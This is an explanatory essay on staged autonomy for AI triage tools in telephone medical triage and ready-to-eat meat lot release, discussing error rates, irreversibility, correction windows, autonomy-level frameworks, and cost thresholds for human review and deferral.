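# Staged autonomy for AI triage when errors cannot be undone

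## Triage tools and errors that cannot be undone

Triage is sorting cases by urgency or risk to decide which get attention, how soon and from whom. Armies had always sorted their wounded, but in the late eighteenth century the French surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey insisted on treating the most dangerously hurt first, whatever their rank. Basu (2026) recounts this history in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* and points out that any system with finite capacity must sort, even if only by who arrives first or complains loudest. Emergency departments, nurse telephone lines and patient portals increasingly use software to make the first estimate of urgency. Food producers and inspectors also have to triage production lots and shipments.

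Some triage tools only give advice, while others have decision authority, meaning that their rating can send out an ambulance or truck, or end a call, without a person approving the case. Staged autonomy means raising a tool's authority in steps, each conditional on evidence, and lowering it when the evidence worsens. This policy is hardest to get right when errors are irreversible, meaning that nothing done afterwards can repair the harm.

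### A caller and a production lot

A 58-year-old woman might call an AI triage line one evening because her chest has felt odd for a while. It isn't exactly painful, and she wonders whether it was something she ate. The tool assigns an urgency level based on her description, her answers to follow-up questions, her age and whatever medical history it can access.

The Dutch out-of-hours telephone service works in a similar way, although a nurse conducts the call. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* (Spek, Dobbe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the nurse picks the most severe symptom from a list of 56 and asks roughly five questions, after which the software produces one of five urgency levels. U1 means that an ambulance is sent at once. U2 means that a clinician sees the patient within an hour, U3 within three hours and U4 within a day, while a caller rated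 U5 gets advice by telephone. The nurse or a supervising general practitioner (GP) can overrule the level, whereas an AI line with full authority would have nobody to do so.

Vague descriptions of symptoms make triage hard. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, examined the records of 480 patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. Fewer than half had come in with chest pain.

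A factory might have a single lot of cooked corned beef, a few thousand pounds made on one day, in a cold store awaiting release. People eat ready-to-eat food like this without cooking it again, so no later step kills any bacteria that contaminate it in the plant. The main worry is *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that grows at refrigerator temperatures. It kills about 260 people a year in the United States, according to an estimate in the *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) by the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the federal agency that inspects meat and poultry.

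A release tool would take in cleaning records, temperature logs, signs of damp or recent building work, and laboratory results for the food and the surfaces that touch it, and return a risk rating. Depending on the rating, the plant would ship the lot, hold it for testing, reprocess it, or destroy it. In some cases, US rules limit the plant's options. Under FSIS's *Control of Listeria monocytogenes in Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2015), a plant may not release product that has touched a *Listeria*-contaminated surface unless it reprocesses the product first.

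### Counting the errors

Under-triage, or a miss, means rating a dangerous case as safe or less urgent than it is. Over-triage, or a false alarm, means rating a harmless case as dangerous or more urgent than it is. In *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, Manten, De Clercq and colleagues (2022) studied 1,433 people who had contacted a Dutch out-of-hours centre about chest pain in 2017. They counted a case as dangerous if the patient died or needed urgent hospital treatment within six weeks, and they counted urgency levels U1 and U2 as high.

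| | Rated high urgency | Rated low urgency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 195 | 40 (misses) | 235 |
| Harmless | 691 (false alarms) | 507 | 1,198 |
| Total | 886 | 547 | 1,433 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous (235 of 1,433, or 16.4%). Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the tool rates as dangerous (195 of 235, or 83%). The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the tool fails to rate as dangerous (40 of 235, or 17%).

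Those same 40 misses are only 2.8% of calls handled, so the choice of denominator matters. Two studies of emergency departments in one Californian hospital network show how much. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* reported under-triage in 3.3% of 5.3 million visits and over-triage in 28.9%. Sax and colleagues looked only at patients who turned out to have a major heart attack, an aortic dissection or bleeding around the brain, and counted 36.7% of them as under-triaged by nurses. Their definition was strict, since a heart attack patient who reached the catheter laboratory within an hour counted as under-triaged unless the nurse had given the top rating. Even so, most of the gap between the two under-triage rates comes from the denominator.

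Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The Dutch protocol rated 49% of callers correctly. A rule that rated every caller as not urgent would have been correct for 84% of them but missed all 235 dangerous cases.

The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate. Among the Dutch callers, 22% of high-urgency ratings were correct. Suppose a tool with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate screened 10,000 food lots, of which 1% were contaminated. It would catch 83 of the 100 contaminated lots, miss 17, and raise about 5,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 70 would be correct. Staff who see that many false alarms have good reason to stop trusting them.

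Raising the threshold for urgency reduces false alarms but increases misses. Manten and colleagues also tried the Marburg Heart Score, a five-item checklist, on the same callers. A threshold of one point produced 5 misses and 1,026 false alarms, while a threshold of two points produced 42 misses and 494 false alarms. A better instrument can reduce false alarms with little increase in misses. INTERCHEST, a six-item score, used with a threshold of two points, raised 460 false alarms against the protocol's 691 and missed 43 callers against the protocol's 40. The comparison was retrospective, and the researchers had to assume that a symptom missing from the record was absent, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

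### Severity, irreversibility, discovery and the correction window

None of these counts shows whether a miss was corrected in ten minutes or killed the patient. Making that distinction requires separating four properties that people tend to lump together when they talk about "high-stakes errors".

Severity is how much harm an error causes if nobody corrects it, and irreversibility is whether anything done later can repair that harm. A person with a violent allergic reaction may be minutes from death and still go home well the next day, so a severe condition can be fully reversible. Throwing away a batch of safe sandwiches is irreversible but usually minor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls irreparable errors catastrophes and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving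 well afterwards. The paper notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes good performance later can offset any error, which would let an algorithm safely try everything once. A triage line cannot safely learn about heart attacks by trying every response, because a patient may die from a wrong one.

Discovering an error late is different from being unable to undo it. A crash is irreversible, but everyone knows of it at once. Contaminated meat usually comes to light slowly. People can fall ill up to two months after eating it, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually needs three to four weeks to establish that a sick person belongs to an outbreak, according to its *Investigation Update* (2026). Sometimes discovery takes far longer. FSIS's *Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak Associated with Ready-to-Eat Meat and Poultry Products* (2025) describes an outbreak that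 investigators had failed to solve when they closed the investigation in early 2024. They traced it only later that year, when a routine product sample matched the patients' bacteria. Yet late discovery does not by itself make an error irreversible. If the whole lot is still in a warehouse freezer after a month, the plant can destroy all of it.

The correction window is the period after a wrong decision when correcting it can still prevent the harm. In practice, an error is correctable only if discovering it and acting on it take less time in total than this window.

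In a heart attack caused by a clot that completely blocks a coronary artery, the muscle beyond the clot dies gradually. Doctors open the artery with a balloon and a stent. Zhou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of primary percutaneous coronary intervention timing on prognosis in STEMI*, cite animal experiments in which 38% of the threatened muscle was dead after 40 minutes, 57% after three hours, 71% after six and 85% after 24. In their own records of 3,720 patients, 2.8% of those treated within six hours of the first symptoms died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those treated later and about 5% of those who never had the emergency procedure. Over the following years, patients treated within six hours had clearly lower mortality than untreated patients. For those treated later, the data could not show whether there was any long-term benefit. The patients came from a single centre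 and were not randomly assigned to groups, so some of the difference may reflect which patients arrive late. Guidelines still recommend the procedure up to 12 hours after symptoms begin.

Time to treatment is counted from the first symptoms, which start well before the call. *The Irreversible March of Time* (Dziewierz, Zdzierak and colleagues, 2025) puts the median time patients take to decide to seek help at about 100 minutes. Suppose the woman with the odd feeling in her chest is having a heart attack and calls at minute 100, and the tool wrongly recommends rest at home. If someone notices the mistake an hour later and sends an ambulance, she is at minute 160, which leaves 200 minutes for transport and treatment before the six-hour mark. If nobody notices until six hours after the call, she is at minute 460. By then most of the threatened muscle has died, and she may die as a result of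 the same wrong rating.

Less drastic misses can also use up the six-hour window. Spek and colleagues found 102 callers with life-threatening conditions whom the Dutch service had rated low urgency. About three-quarters of them were rated U3, to be seen within three hours. A caller at minute 100 who waits the full three hours is seen at minute 280. Adding the 90 minutes that guidelines allow a hospital to open the artery brings the total to 370 minutes, which is over six hours even without travel time.

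Later steps in care can leave time to correct a triage error. In the Californian emergency departments, 16% of major heart attack patients received only a mid-level urgency rating, yet Sax and colleagues found no meaningful delay in their care. Nurses there follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and the median time to ordering one was under five minutes whether or not the initial rating was right. Aortic dissection has no comparable safeguard. Under-triaged patients with that condition waited about nine minutes longer for a scan order and about an hour longer for transfer or admission. Telephone triage cannot include an ECG, so a rating error that would matter little in a hospital can decide the outcome for someone at home.

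With food, an error becomes harder to undo once the lot leaves the building. CDC describes an outbreak in which a routine FSIS sample, taken in March 2025, found *Listeria* in a lot of chicken fettuccine alfredo. The maker, FreshRealm, had not distributed that lot, and it never reached a customer. Other meals containing contaminated pasta did reach customers. FreshRealm recalled its chicken fettuccine in June 2025, and further recalls followed. By the end of the outbreak, investigators had counted 28 people ill and seven dead.

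A recall can undo a release only for food that nobody has eaten yet. The corned beef in FSIS's *City Foods, Inc. Recalls Ready-To-Eat Pastrami and Corned Beef Products* (2026) was produced on July 16, 2026, and recalled on August 8, 23 days into its 60-day shelf life. It had already been distributed nationwide, though FSIS knew of no confirmed illnesses. *Factors associated with recovery of meat products following recalls* (Seys, Sampedro and Hedberg, 2016) found that companies reported recovering about 33% of the meat in US recalls for dangerous strains of *E. coli* from 2000 to 2012. They recovered less when more days had passed since production and when illnesses had prompted the recall. Households throw away some of the rest, so the unrecovered share overstates what people ate. *Assessment of Meat and Poultry Product Recalls Due to Salmonella Contamination* estimates that recalls linked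 to known illnesses still prevented 19,000 *Salmonella* cases from 2003 through 2012. Sometimes it is too late for a recall. Provisioner (2025) reported that in October 2025 FSIS issued a *Listeria* alert for ready-to-eat meals but did not request a recall, because shops had already stopped selling them.

### Harm from review and delay

People also miss dangerous cases, so having a person approve every rating before it takes effect is only a partial safeguard. The nurses whom Spek and colleagues studied had decision software and a supervising GP, but the service still gave low urgency to 32% of callers with a life-threatening condition. In the Danish study *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, physicians who reviewed recorded calls judged that GPs had under-triaged 7.3% to a clinically relevant degree and nurses using decision software 3.7%, though the nurses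 raised more false alarms. Software can do worse than any of these clinicians. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

Food inspection has a similar problem. Before the 2024 *Listeria* outbreak at a Boar's Head plant in Virginia, inspectors had repeatedly recorded meat residue on equipment, condensation dripping onto exposed product, and broken floors. The outbreak made 61 people ill and killed ten. FSIS later concluded that inspectors need better training and tools to recognise when a series of separate violations indicates a systemic failure.

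Human review also delays every case in the queue, including those the tool rated correctly. Dziewierz and colleagues report that each 30 minutes of delay in opening the artery raises a heart attack patient's risk of dying within a year by 7.5%. For aortic dissection near the heart, Sax and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5% to 2% mortality for every hour after symptoms begin. A two-hour night-time wait for a reviewer would therefore carry a very roughly 1% to 4% risk of death for a caller with this condition, whatever the reviewer then decided. Rating everyone as urgent would not solve the problem, because false alarms occupy the ambulances and clinicians that truly urgent cases need. Refusing to give a rating would not solve it either, because a triage line that declines to judge vague chest discomfort and advises the caller to see her doctor in the morning has in effect rated her as low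 urgency.

Waiting does much less harm in the case of the corned beef. Since 2013 FSIS has required plants to hold any ready-to-eat lot that the agency is testing for pathogens until the results come back negative. Results mostly arrive within two days, according to the trade magazine Food Safety, which is a small part of a 60-day shelf life. FSIS estimated that the rule would have prevented 49 of 251 recalls between 2007 and 2010. The rule covers only the agency's own tests. OFW Law's *USDA-FSIS' "Test and Hold" Policy* notes that plants are still only advised to hold products they test themselves.

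The trade-off is different for a fresh chicken salad that keeps for only a few days. FSIS's *Not Applying the Mark of Inspection Pending Certain Test Results* (2012) addresses such products by letting small plants make a separate, smaller lot on sampling days, and by starting laboratory work on the day a sample arrives, including Saturdays. A long hold is certain to ruin good food and only might prevent an infection, though it is often still the right choice. For the woman on the telephone, a hold uses up the hours in which treatment would have worked. Withholding authority from a triage tool therefore has its own miss rate and delay, and anyone who chooses to do so has to measure both.

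## Levels of decision authority

Weighing those drawbacks requires more options than switching a tool on or off. An autonomy level defines how an AI tool and people divide decision authority for one kind of action. Engineers have written scales of such levels for almost fifty years.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a human operator and a computer could share control of a remote underwater vehicle's arms and sensors. In the usual wording of its ten levels, the computer gives no help at level 1. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7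 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for triage because if a busy nurse does nothing, the caller's rating stays pending at level 5 but takes effect at level 6.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A telephone line could automatically fetch the caller's medical history and calculate her risk, leave the choice of urgency level entirely to a nurse, and then dispatch the ambulance automatically. On another line, a nurse could ask all the questions and type in the answers, and software could then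 choose the level. Both lines are partly automated, but only the second lets software decide how urgent the call is. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected.

Newer scales for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, still rank autonomy along a single line. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, or how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, or how well it performs on tests. It adds that most evaluations of autonomy nonetheless rely on capability tests. A system can easily have much of one and little of the other. For example, a hospital can give an excellent diagnostic model no authority at all but let a crude rule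 cancel unconfirmed appointments without approval.

### The A0 to A4 gradient

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for clinical AI. The right-hand column applies them to the telephone line.

| Level | Name | On the telephone line, the tool might |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | show the nurse the caller's medication list |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | suggest that the caller is a U2 |
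| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | fill in an ambulance request for the nurse to send |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | send an ambulance itself to callers with certain listed signs |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | follow a caller for hours, re-rating her and changing the plan |

Two facts fix the level: whether the tool can execute the action, and whether a person authorises it in each particular case.

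Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A1, a nurse who accepts a suggestion must still order the ambulance herself. At A2, the order is ready to run, but she must first give explicit and informed authorisation for that caller. The difference is more than clerical because filling in a request takes a minute, in which she may notice that something is wrong. When the form is already complete, agreeing takes one click and is easier than disagreeing.

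The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the tool's action takes effect without anyone authorising that particular case at the time. People still set the limits in advance, but a rule that a medical director signed in January does not count as authorisation for a particular call in June. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws a similar line between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously, and argues that human oversight matters most when it comes before a high-consequence or irreversible action. At A2 a reviewer can catch a wrong rating before it has any effect, whereas at A3 the correction window opens as soon as the tool acts, and someone has to discover the error before the window closes.

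Liu and Liu assign a level to a task-action pair within its workflow. The task might be assessing chest pain, and the action might be sending an ambulance or ending the call. A single level for the whole product would suit these actions poorly, because a level low enough for ending calls would delay ambulances. The level also depends on the workflow. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that needs a nurse's approval and then sets it to proceed if nobody responds within five minutes. The action moves from A2 to A3, even though the supplier's software is unchanged.

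A higher level of autonomy is not always riskier. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats risk as partly independent of autonomy, since it also depends on how invasive and reversible a procedure is. In triage, an AI that sends an ambulance without approval may well be safer than one that tells a caller to rest at home with the approval of a nurse who had only ten seconds to review the decision.

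Two documents accompany the gradient. An "automation scope of practice" records what the tool may do and under which conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a new surgeon may perform. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. If the conditions are not met, the operator withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. The proposal is conceptual so far, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different assessors would assign the same level to an action, and of how the scheme affects care.

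### Earning a higher level

On this gradient, an action need not gain autonomy and may stay at A1 or A2 permanently. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels as stages that a tool reaches by accumulating evidence. Its design has a core of fixed clinical rules and an AI assistant that checks the core's output against the patient's circumstances. At level 1, monitoring and alerting, the assistant only flags discrepancies. At level 2, validated recommendation, it can suggest changes, help draft messages and propose which cases people should look at first, and people review everything it produces. At level 3, limited direct participation, it acts by itself in narrowly defined uses under continued supervision.

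The first level in Zabolotnii and colleagues' three-level scheme corresponds roughly to A0 and A1, and the third to A3, with no counterpart to A4. Level 2 straddles A1 and A2, which is a weakness because a tool could go from making suggestions to preparing one-click orders without anyone treating the change as a promotion. Zabolotnii and colleagues do more to explain why authority should move at all. They want it to follow from stable behaviour, controlled risk and the results of real reviews, and they warn against treating autonomy as the natural reward for a good model. They give no figure for how much evidence is enough.

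Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reports that the American Medical Association's October framework for AI agents requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. Outside medicine, this approach is usually called graduated autonomy, and operators relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A good record is only part of the case for a higher level of authority, however, because irreversible actions may still need human approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for instance, asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond limits the user has set.

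### Choosing a level for an action

The most explicit assignment rule comes from software security. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses five properties of an action:

- Consequence is the severity of the harm if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility is whether people can undo the action, and how quickly. Ghanem considers it the most important property, because it "converts an error into a cost".
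- Time-criticality compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent reviewer needs.
- Verifiability is whether a check exists that is independent of the tool.
- Adversarial exposure is whether someone can manipulate the inputs. In triage, callers may learn which words bring an ambulance, and a plant may tidy up its cleaning records.

Ghanem's levels L1 to L3 resemble A1 to A3, but L4 is full autonomy without A4's adaptive management. An action qualifies for L4 if it is easy to undo, low in consequence, independently checkable and hard to manipulate. It qualifies for L3 if it fails only one of those conditions, or if there is no time for review and it is reversible or checkable. Severe or irreversible actions that leave time for review go to L2, where a person approves each one. If no independent check exists and the consequences are high, the tool only advises. People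 always decide whether to change the limits or replace the model.

The assignment rule has a gap for irreversible errors. Ghanem defines L3 as a set of reversible actions, but the rule also admits urgent actions that are checkable but not reversible. For example, the fresh chicken salad spoils within days, which leaves little time to deliberate, and a laboratory can test it. The rule would therefore let a tool release it without approval, even though the definition excludes this because nobody can recall the salad once people have eaten it.

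The frameworks differ more sharply on time pressure. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* lists triage prioritisation among the tasks to classify, and reserves for physicians any high-stakes judgement that has time-critical consequences, is hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm. Ghanem concludes that if the decision cannot wait for a reviewer, the only choices are bounded autonomy and no automation. Both positions make sense, depending on how soon a person can respond. Reserving the chest pain call for a physician does little harm if one answers within two minutes, but a two-hour wait uses up much of the time in which treatment works. Even then, the urgency justifies letting the tool send an ambulance, but not letting it tell the patient to go to bed.

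*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) limits the authority of robots and other machines that act physically on patients according to how recoverable their failures are. A machine must show competence, but competence cannot raise its authority above that limit. The limit depends on whether people would detect a failure, whether they could interrupt it, whether they could reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences are bounded. In the paper's example, a system that repositions patients is restricted, redesigned or refused if it fails these criteria.

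The ceiling is useful for triage because it directs attention to the workflow. Even with a more accurate model, a wrongly reassured caller would still be alone at home, where nobody would notice the mistake. A nurse who phoned every reassured caller after 30 minutes might notice it. The woman who first called at minute 100 would get her callback at minute 130, with most of the six-hour treatment period left.

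A second opinion raises verifiability only if it fails on different cases from the tool. Ghanem measures this by comparing how often a checker misses the tool's own errors with how often it misses errors planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose a tool misses 17% of dangerous callers, as the Dutch protocol did, and a checker misses 20% of planted errors. If the checker were independent, the two together would miss 3.4% of dangerous callers. If it missed 60% of the tool's own errors, the ratio would be 3 and together they would miss 10.2%. Ratios above 1 are likely in triage because some cases, such as an aortic dissection without chest pain, are hard for both nurses and software. Two AI models with similar training data may miss even more of the same cases. An ECG or a bacterial culture depends on different evidence, although a culture covers only the part of the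 lot that the laboratory sampled.

### Five actions of one tool

If a company sells the same risk-rating software to the telephone service and to the corned beef plant, the criteria set a separate limit on decision authority for each of the software's actions.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can people undo it? | Time for review | Independent check | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank callers waiting for a nurse | A dangerous caller waits longer | Yes, while she is on the line | Too little, as the order keeps changing | The nurse's questions, once she answers | A3 |
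| Advise the nurse on urgency | The nurse may follow a wrong rating | Yes, until she acts | Minutes | The nurse's own questions | A1 |
| Book a GP visit for a caller whom a nurse has judged non-urgent | A wasted or inconvenient slot | Yes | Ample, but hardly worth using | The nurse's earlier judgement | A3 |
| Send home: end the call with advice to rest | An untreated heart attack | For a few hours, if someone notices | Minutes | None by telephone | A1 |
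| Release a lot | Illness and deaths | Until it ships, and only partly afterwards | Days | Laboratory culture | A2 |

These are judgements, and a service with different staffing could reasonably reach others. Ranking is the least obvious. If nurses take the next caller on the list, the tool's order takes effect without anyone approving it, which makes ranking A3 even though it sounds like advice. Ghanem would allow full autonomy for ranking security alerts, reasoning that ranking changes nothing in the system under protection. A low place in a patient queue, however, delays care, so the limits on an A3 ranking tool should include a maximum wait that no rating can extend.

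Booking is assigned to A3 only because a nurse has already ruled out an emergency. If the tool booked a visit for tomorrow when the caller needed an ambulance tonight, the effect would be the same as sending the caller home. Releasing a lot is limited to A2 because there is time for a manager to decide. The manager should have the laboratory result first, because approval without it would not be an independent check.

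The cautious alternatives to the last two actions can have higher ceilings. A tool could place a lot on hold at A3, since a manager can lift the hold the next morning. Sending ambulances at A3 is easier to justify than sending callers home, but it needs narrow limits because, given the false alarms in the Dutch chest pain data, sending an ambulance for every high-urgency rating would waste most of the trips.

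### One number for decision, override and detection

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, try to put authority and later correction on one scale. They write the expected loss per decision as

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. The middle term is the useful addition because a plant can reduce it without improving the model.

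The level A runs from 0 to 1:

A = max(decision, override, detection)

The decision term is 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves and 1 if the system decides. The override term rises towards 1 as people lose the ability to stop the action, and the detection term rises towards 1 as failures take longer to surface. Srivastava and Sah argue that taking the maximum, a weakest-link rule, fits wherever any one weakness can lead to unchecked harm. They mention an average and a product as alternatives and leave the choice to empirical testing.

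The corned beef lot shows what is at stake in that choice. The scores below are invented for three ways of running the plant.

| Arrangement | Decision | Override | Detection | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool releases the lot, which stays in the cold store until a test comes back | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Manager approves, trucks leave at once, no test | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
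| Manager approves, lot stays in the cold store for days, no test | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third arrangement is hardly safer than the second, because being able to stop a lot is useless if nobody learns that it is contaminated. The maximum correctly scores the two about equally, while the average makes the third look much safer. But the maximum also scores the first arrangement no better than the third, although the first would catch most contaminated lots before anyone ate them. This is because the maximum is 1 whenever the system decides, regardless of testing or holding.

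The rule fails because the three terms play different roles. Correcting an error after release requires both detection and override, so correction is only as reliable as the weaker of the two. A manager's approval before release is a separate barrier, and a contaminated lot has to get past both approval and correction. Multiplying the decision term by the larger of the other two would give 0.2, 0.45 and 0.5, which is a more sensible order. This is still a rough fix, since nobody has measured how such scores relate to actual harm.

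The paper's case study departs from the rule. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah describe the firm's trading as fully autonomous but set A at about 0.9, although their definition would give 1. They estimate that the loss would have been 83% lower at A = 0.3, but under the rule, A can be 0.3 only if people make every decision.

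Two of the formula's assumptions also fit triage poorly. It assumes that harm follows whenever a wrong output takes effect, but the rapid ECG protected under-triaged heart attack patients in California. It also assumes that harm occurs only after a failure, but a patient whom the tool rated correctly can deteriorate while waiting for a reviewer. The formula is more useful as a list of what to measure than as a way to set the level.

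### Advice that people rarely overrule

One objection to any single label, whether A1 or 0.5, is that it shows who formally decides but not how much the tool influences that person. Suppose a tool wrongly rates 40 callers with dangerous conditions as low urgency. At A3, all 40 ratings take effect. At A1, if nurses correct one wrong rating in ten, 36 still take effect. The outcomes differ by only four callers, although the labels are far apart on the scale. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, makes this a practical concern.

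*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of published studies, points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but does not show that the signer had real authority. To have real authority, the signer also needs adequate information, time, competence and independence, and a practical way to stop the process.

A tool's autonomy label shows who may stop an action and whether anyone must review the case first, but not whether that review changes anything. It is therefore best to keep the label and report the tool's influence on decisions beside it. Liu and Liu's gradient does this by describing decision influence separately from the right to execute. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* similarly calls for separate accounts of what a robot can do, what the AI recommends, how far the workflow runs without human input, and who approves, overrides and answers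 for the result. To check whether review changes anything, a service can compare how often its nurses overrule the tool with how often the tool is wrong. By Ghanem's test, a reviewer who never overrules a tool with a known error rate is not reviewing the tool's output.

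## When the AI decides a case and when it hands it over

An autonomy level applies to a kind of action, but a tool can treat cases within that level differently. A booking tool at A3 can arrange most GP visits itself and escalate the rest, which means passing them to a person to decide. Since at least 1970, pattern recognition researchers have studied how to choose which cases to escalate, usually calling this rejection, abstention or deferral.

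### Chow's reject option

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) supplied the basic rule. A classifier may decline to answer a case, which incurs a fixed loss. It calculates the expected loss of each possible answer given what it has observed, and declines if even the lowest is greater than that fixed loss. No other rule has a lower average loss, provided that the classifier's probabilities are exact.

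The rule needs errors and refusals in the same units, and people rarely agree on how many minutes of a nurse's time equal a death. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses two ways to avoid that comparison. A service can cap the average loss among the cases the tool decides and let it decide as many as the cap allows. Or it can fix the share of cases the tool must decide and minimise the loss among them. Both produce a rule of the same form as Chow's, in which the tool accepts cases with an expected loss below a cut-off and escalates those above it. Arguments about money, caps and staffing are therefore about where to put the cut-off. Wherever it is, the tool has to rank cases correctly by expected loss.

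### The review threshold

Chow's cost of refusal is the same whoever takes over. In triage the person taking over also makes mistakes, so the threshold needs another term. Suppose the tool has rated a caller as safe. Let p be the chance that this rating is wrong, L the average loss from such an error, s the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the service pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is c + p(1 − s)L. Review is worthwhile when

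pL > c + p(1 − s)L, which simplifies to p > c / (sL)

Suppose a few minutes of a nurse's time cost $30, the error would be fatal, and the service values a death at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use. If nurses catch 80% of wrong ratings, a nurse should check the rating unless the chance of error is below $30 / (0.8 × $10 million), or about one in 267,000.

Existing triage makes far more errors than this threshold allows. In Manten and colleagues' chest pain study, 7.3% of the low-urgency ratings were wrong, nearly 20,000 times the threshold. Most misses are not fatal, so L should be lower. If one miss in a hundred were fatal and the rest cost little, L would be $100,000 and the threshold would be 375 in a million. The 7.3% error rate would still be about 200 times that.

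Even a far better tool would be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below the 4-in-a-million threshold, a service would need about 800,000 "safe" ratings with known outcomes and no errors among them. At 200 such ratings a day, this would take 11 years, and the supplier would have replaced the software long before then. Also, p is the error probability for callers like the one on the line, so a low average over all callers would not show that p is low for a 58-year-old with an odd feeling in her chest. For fatal errors, the threshold can be too low for test data to verify. The rule then amounts to reviewing every case, which is a good reason to keep the send-home action at A1.

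At higher values of p, review can be worse than acting at once. Suppose an unnecessary ambulance costs F = $1,000 and a necessary one always prevents the loss. Sending an ambulance without review is then better than asking a nurse when p exceeds (F − c) / ((1 − s)L + F), which is about 0.05% with the fatal-error figures, because the nurse would wrongly reassure one in five callers who are in danger. This calculation holds only while ambulances are plentiful. When they run short, F has to include the harm to whoever waits for the next one, and review is best over a wider range of p.

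### Adding the chance of correction

So far the formula treats every unreviewed error as final. Let q be the probability that someone discovers the error and corrects it within the correction window. Only a share 1 − q of the errors then causes the loss, and the threshold becomes

p > c / (s(1 − q)L)

| Chance of correction in time (q) | Review if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 in a million |
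| 0.5 | 8 in a million |
| 0.9 | 38 in a million |
| 0.99 | 375 in a million |
| 0.999 | 3,750 in a million |

A longer correction window raises q because more errors come to light before it closes. If they come to light at a steady rate, after two days on average, the share still hidden after W days is e^(−W/2), which multiplies the threshold by e^(W/2). With the same costs as before, keeping the corned beef in the cold store for two days raises the threshold from 4 to 10 in a million, and ten days raises it to about 560 in a million.

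This assumes that a long enough hold would reveal every error. If one contaminated lot in ten gives no sign until people fall ill, q cannot exceed 0.9, and the threshold stays at or below 38 in a million however long the plant holds the lot. Beyond a certain point, improving the test helps more than extending the hold.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer and the later check catch errors independently. If both catch the same easy errors, a service could correctly conclude that the first review is not worth doing and still have an unacceptable number of deaths. The threshold only compares review with no review, so a service cannot use it to determine whether either is safe enough.

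### Comparing the tool with its reviewer

People are much better at some cases than at others, which a single value of s doesn't show. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which designers train a tool to consider the strengths and biases of whoever will receive a case when it decides whether to pass that case on. In the paper's experiments, this made the combined system more accurate and less biased, and it helped even when the people were inconsistent.

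Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, derived the best escalation rule for any given tool when people can handle only a limited share of cases. A case goes to a person if the tool's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a cut-off, which is set so that the escalated cases stay within that limit. When there are enough people, the cut-off is zero and each case goes to whichever has the lower expected loss. In the notation above, the difference in expected loss is psL, and the cut-off replaces c.

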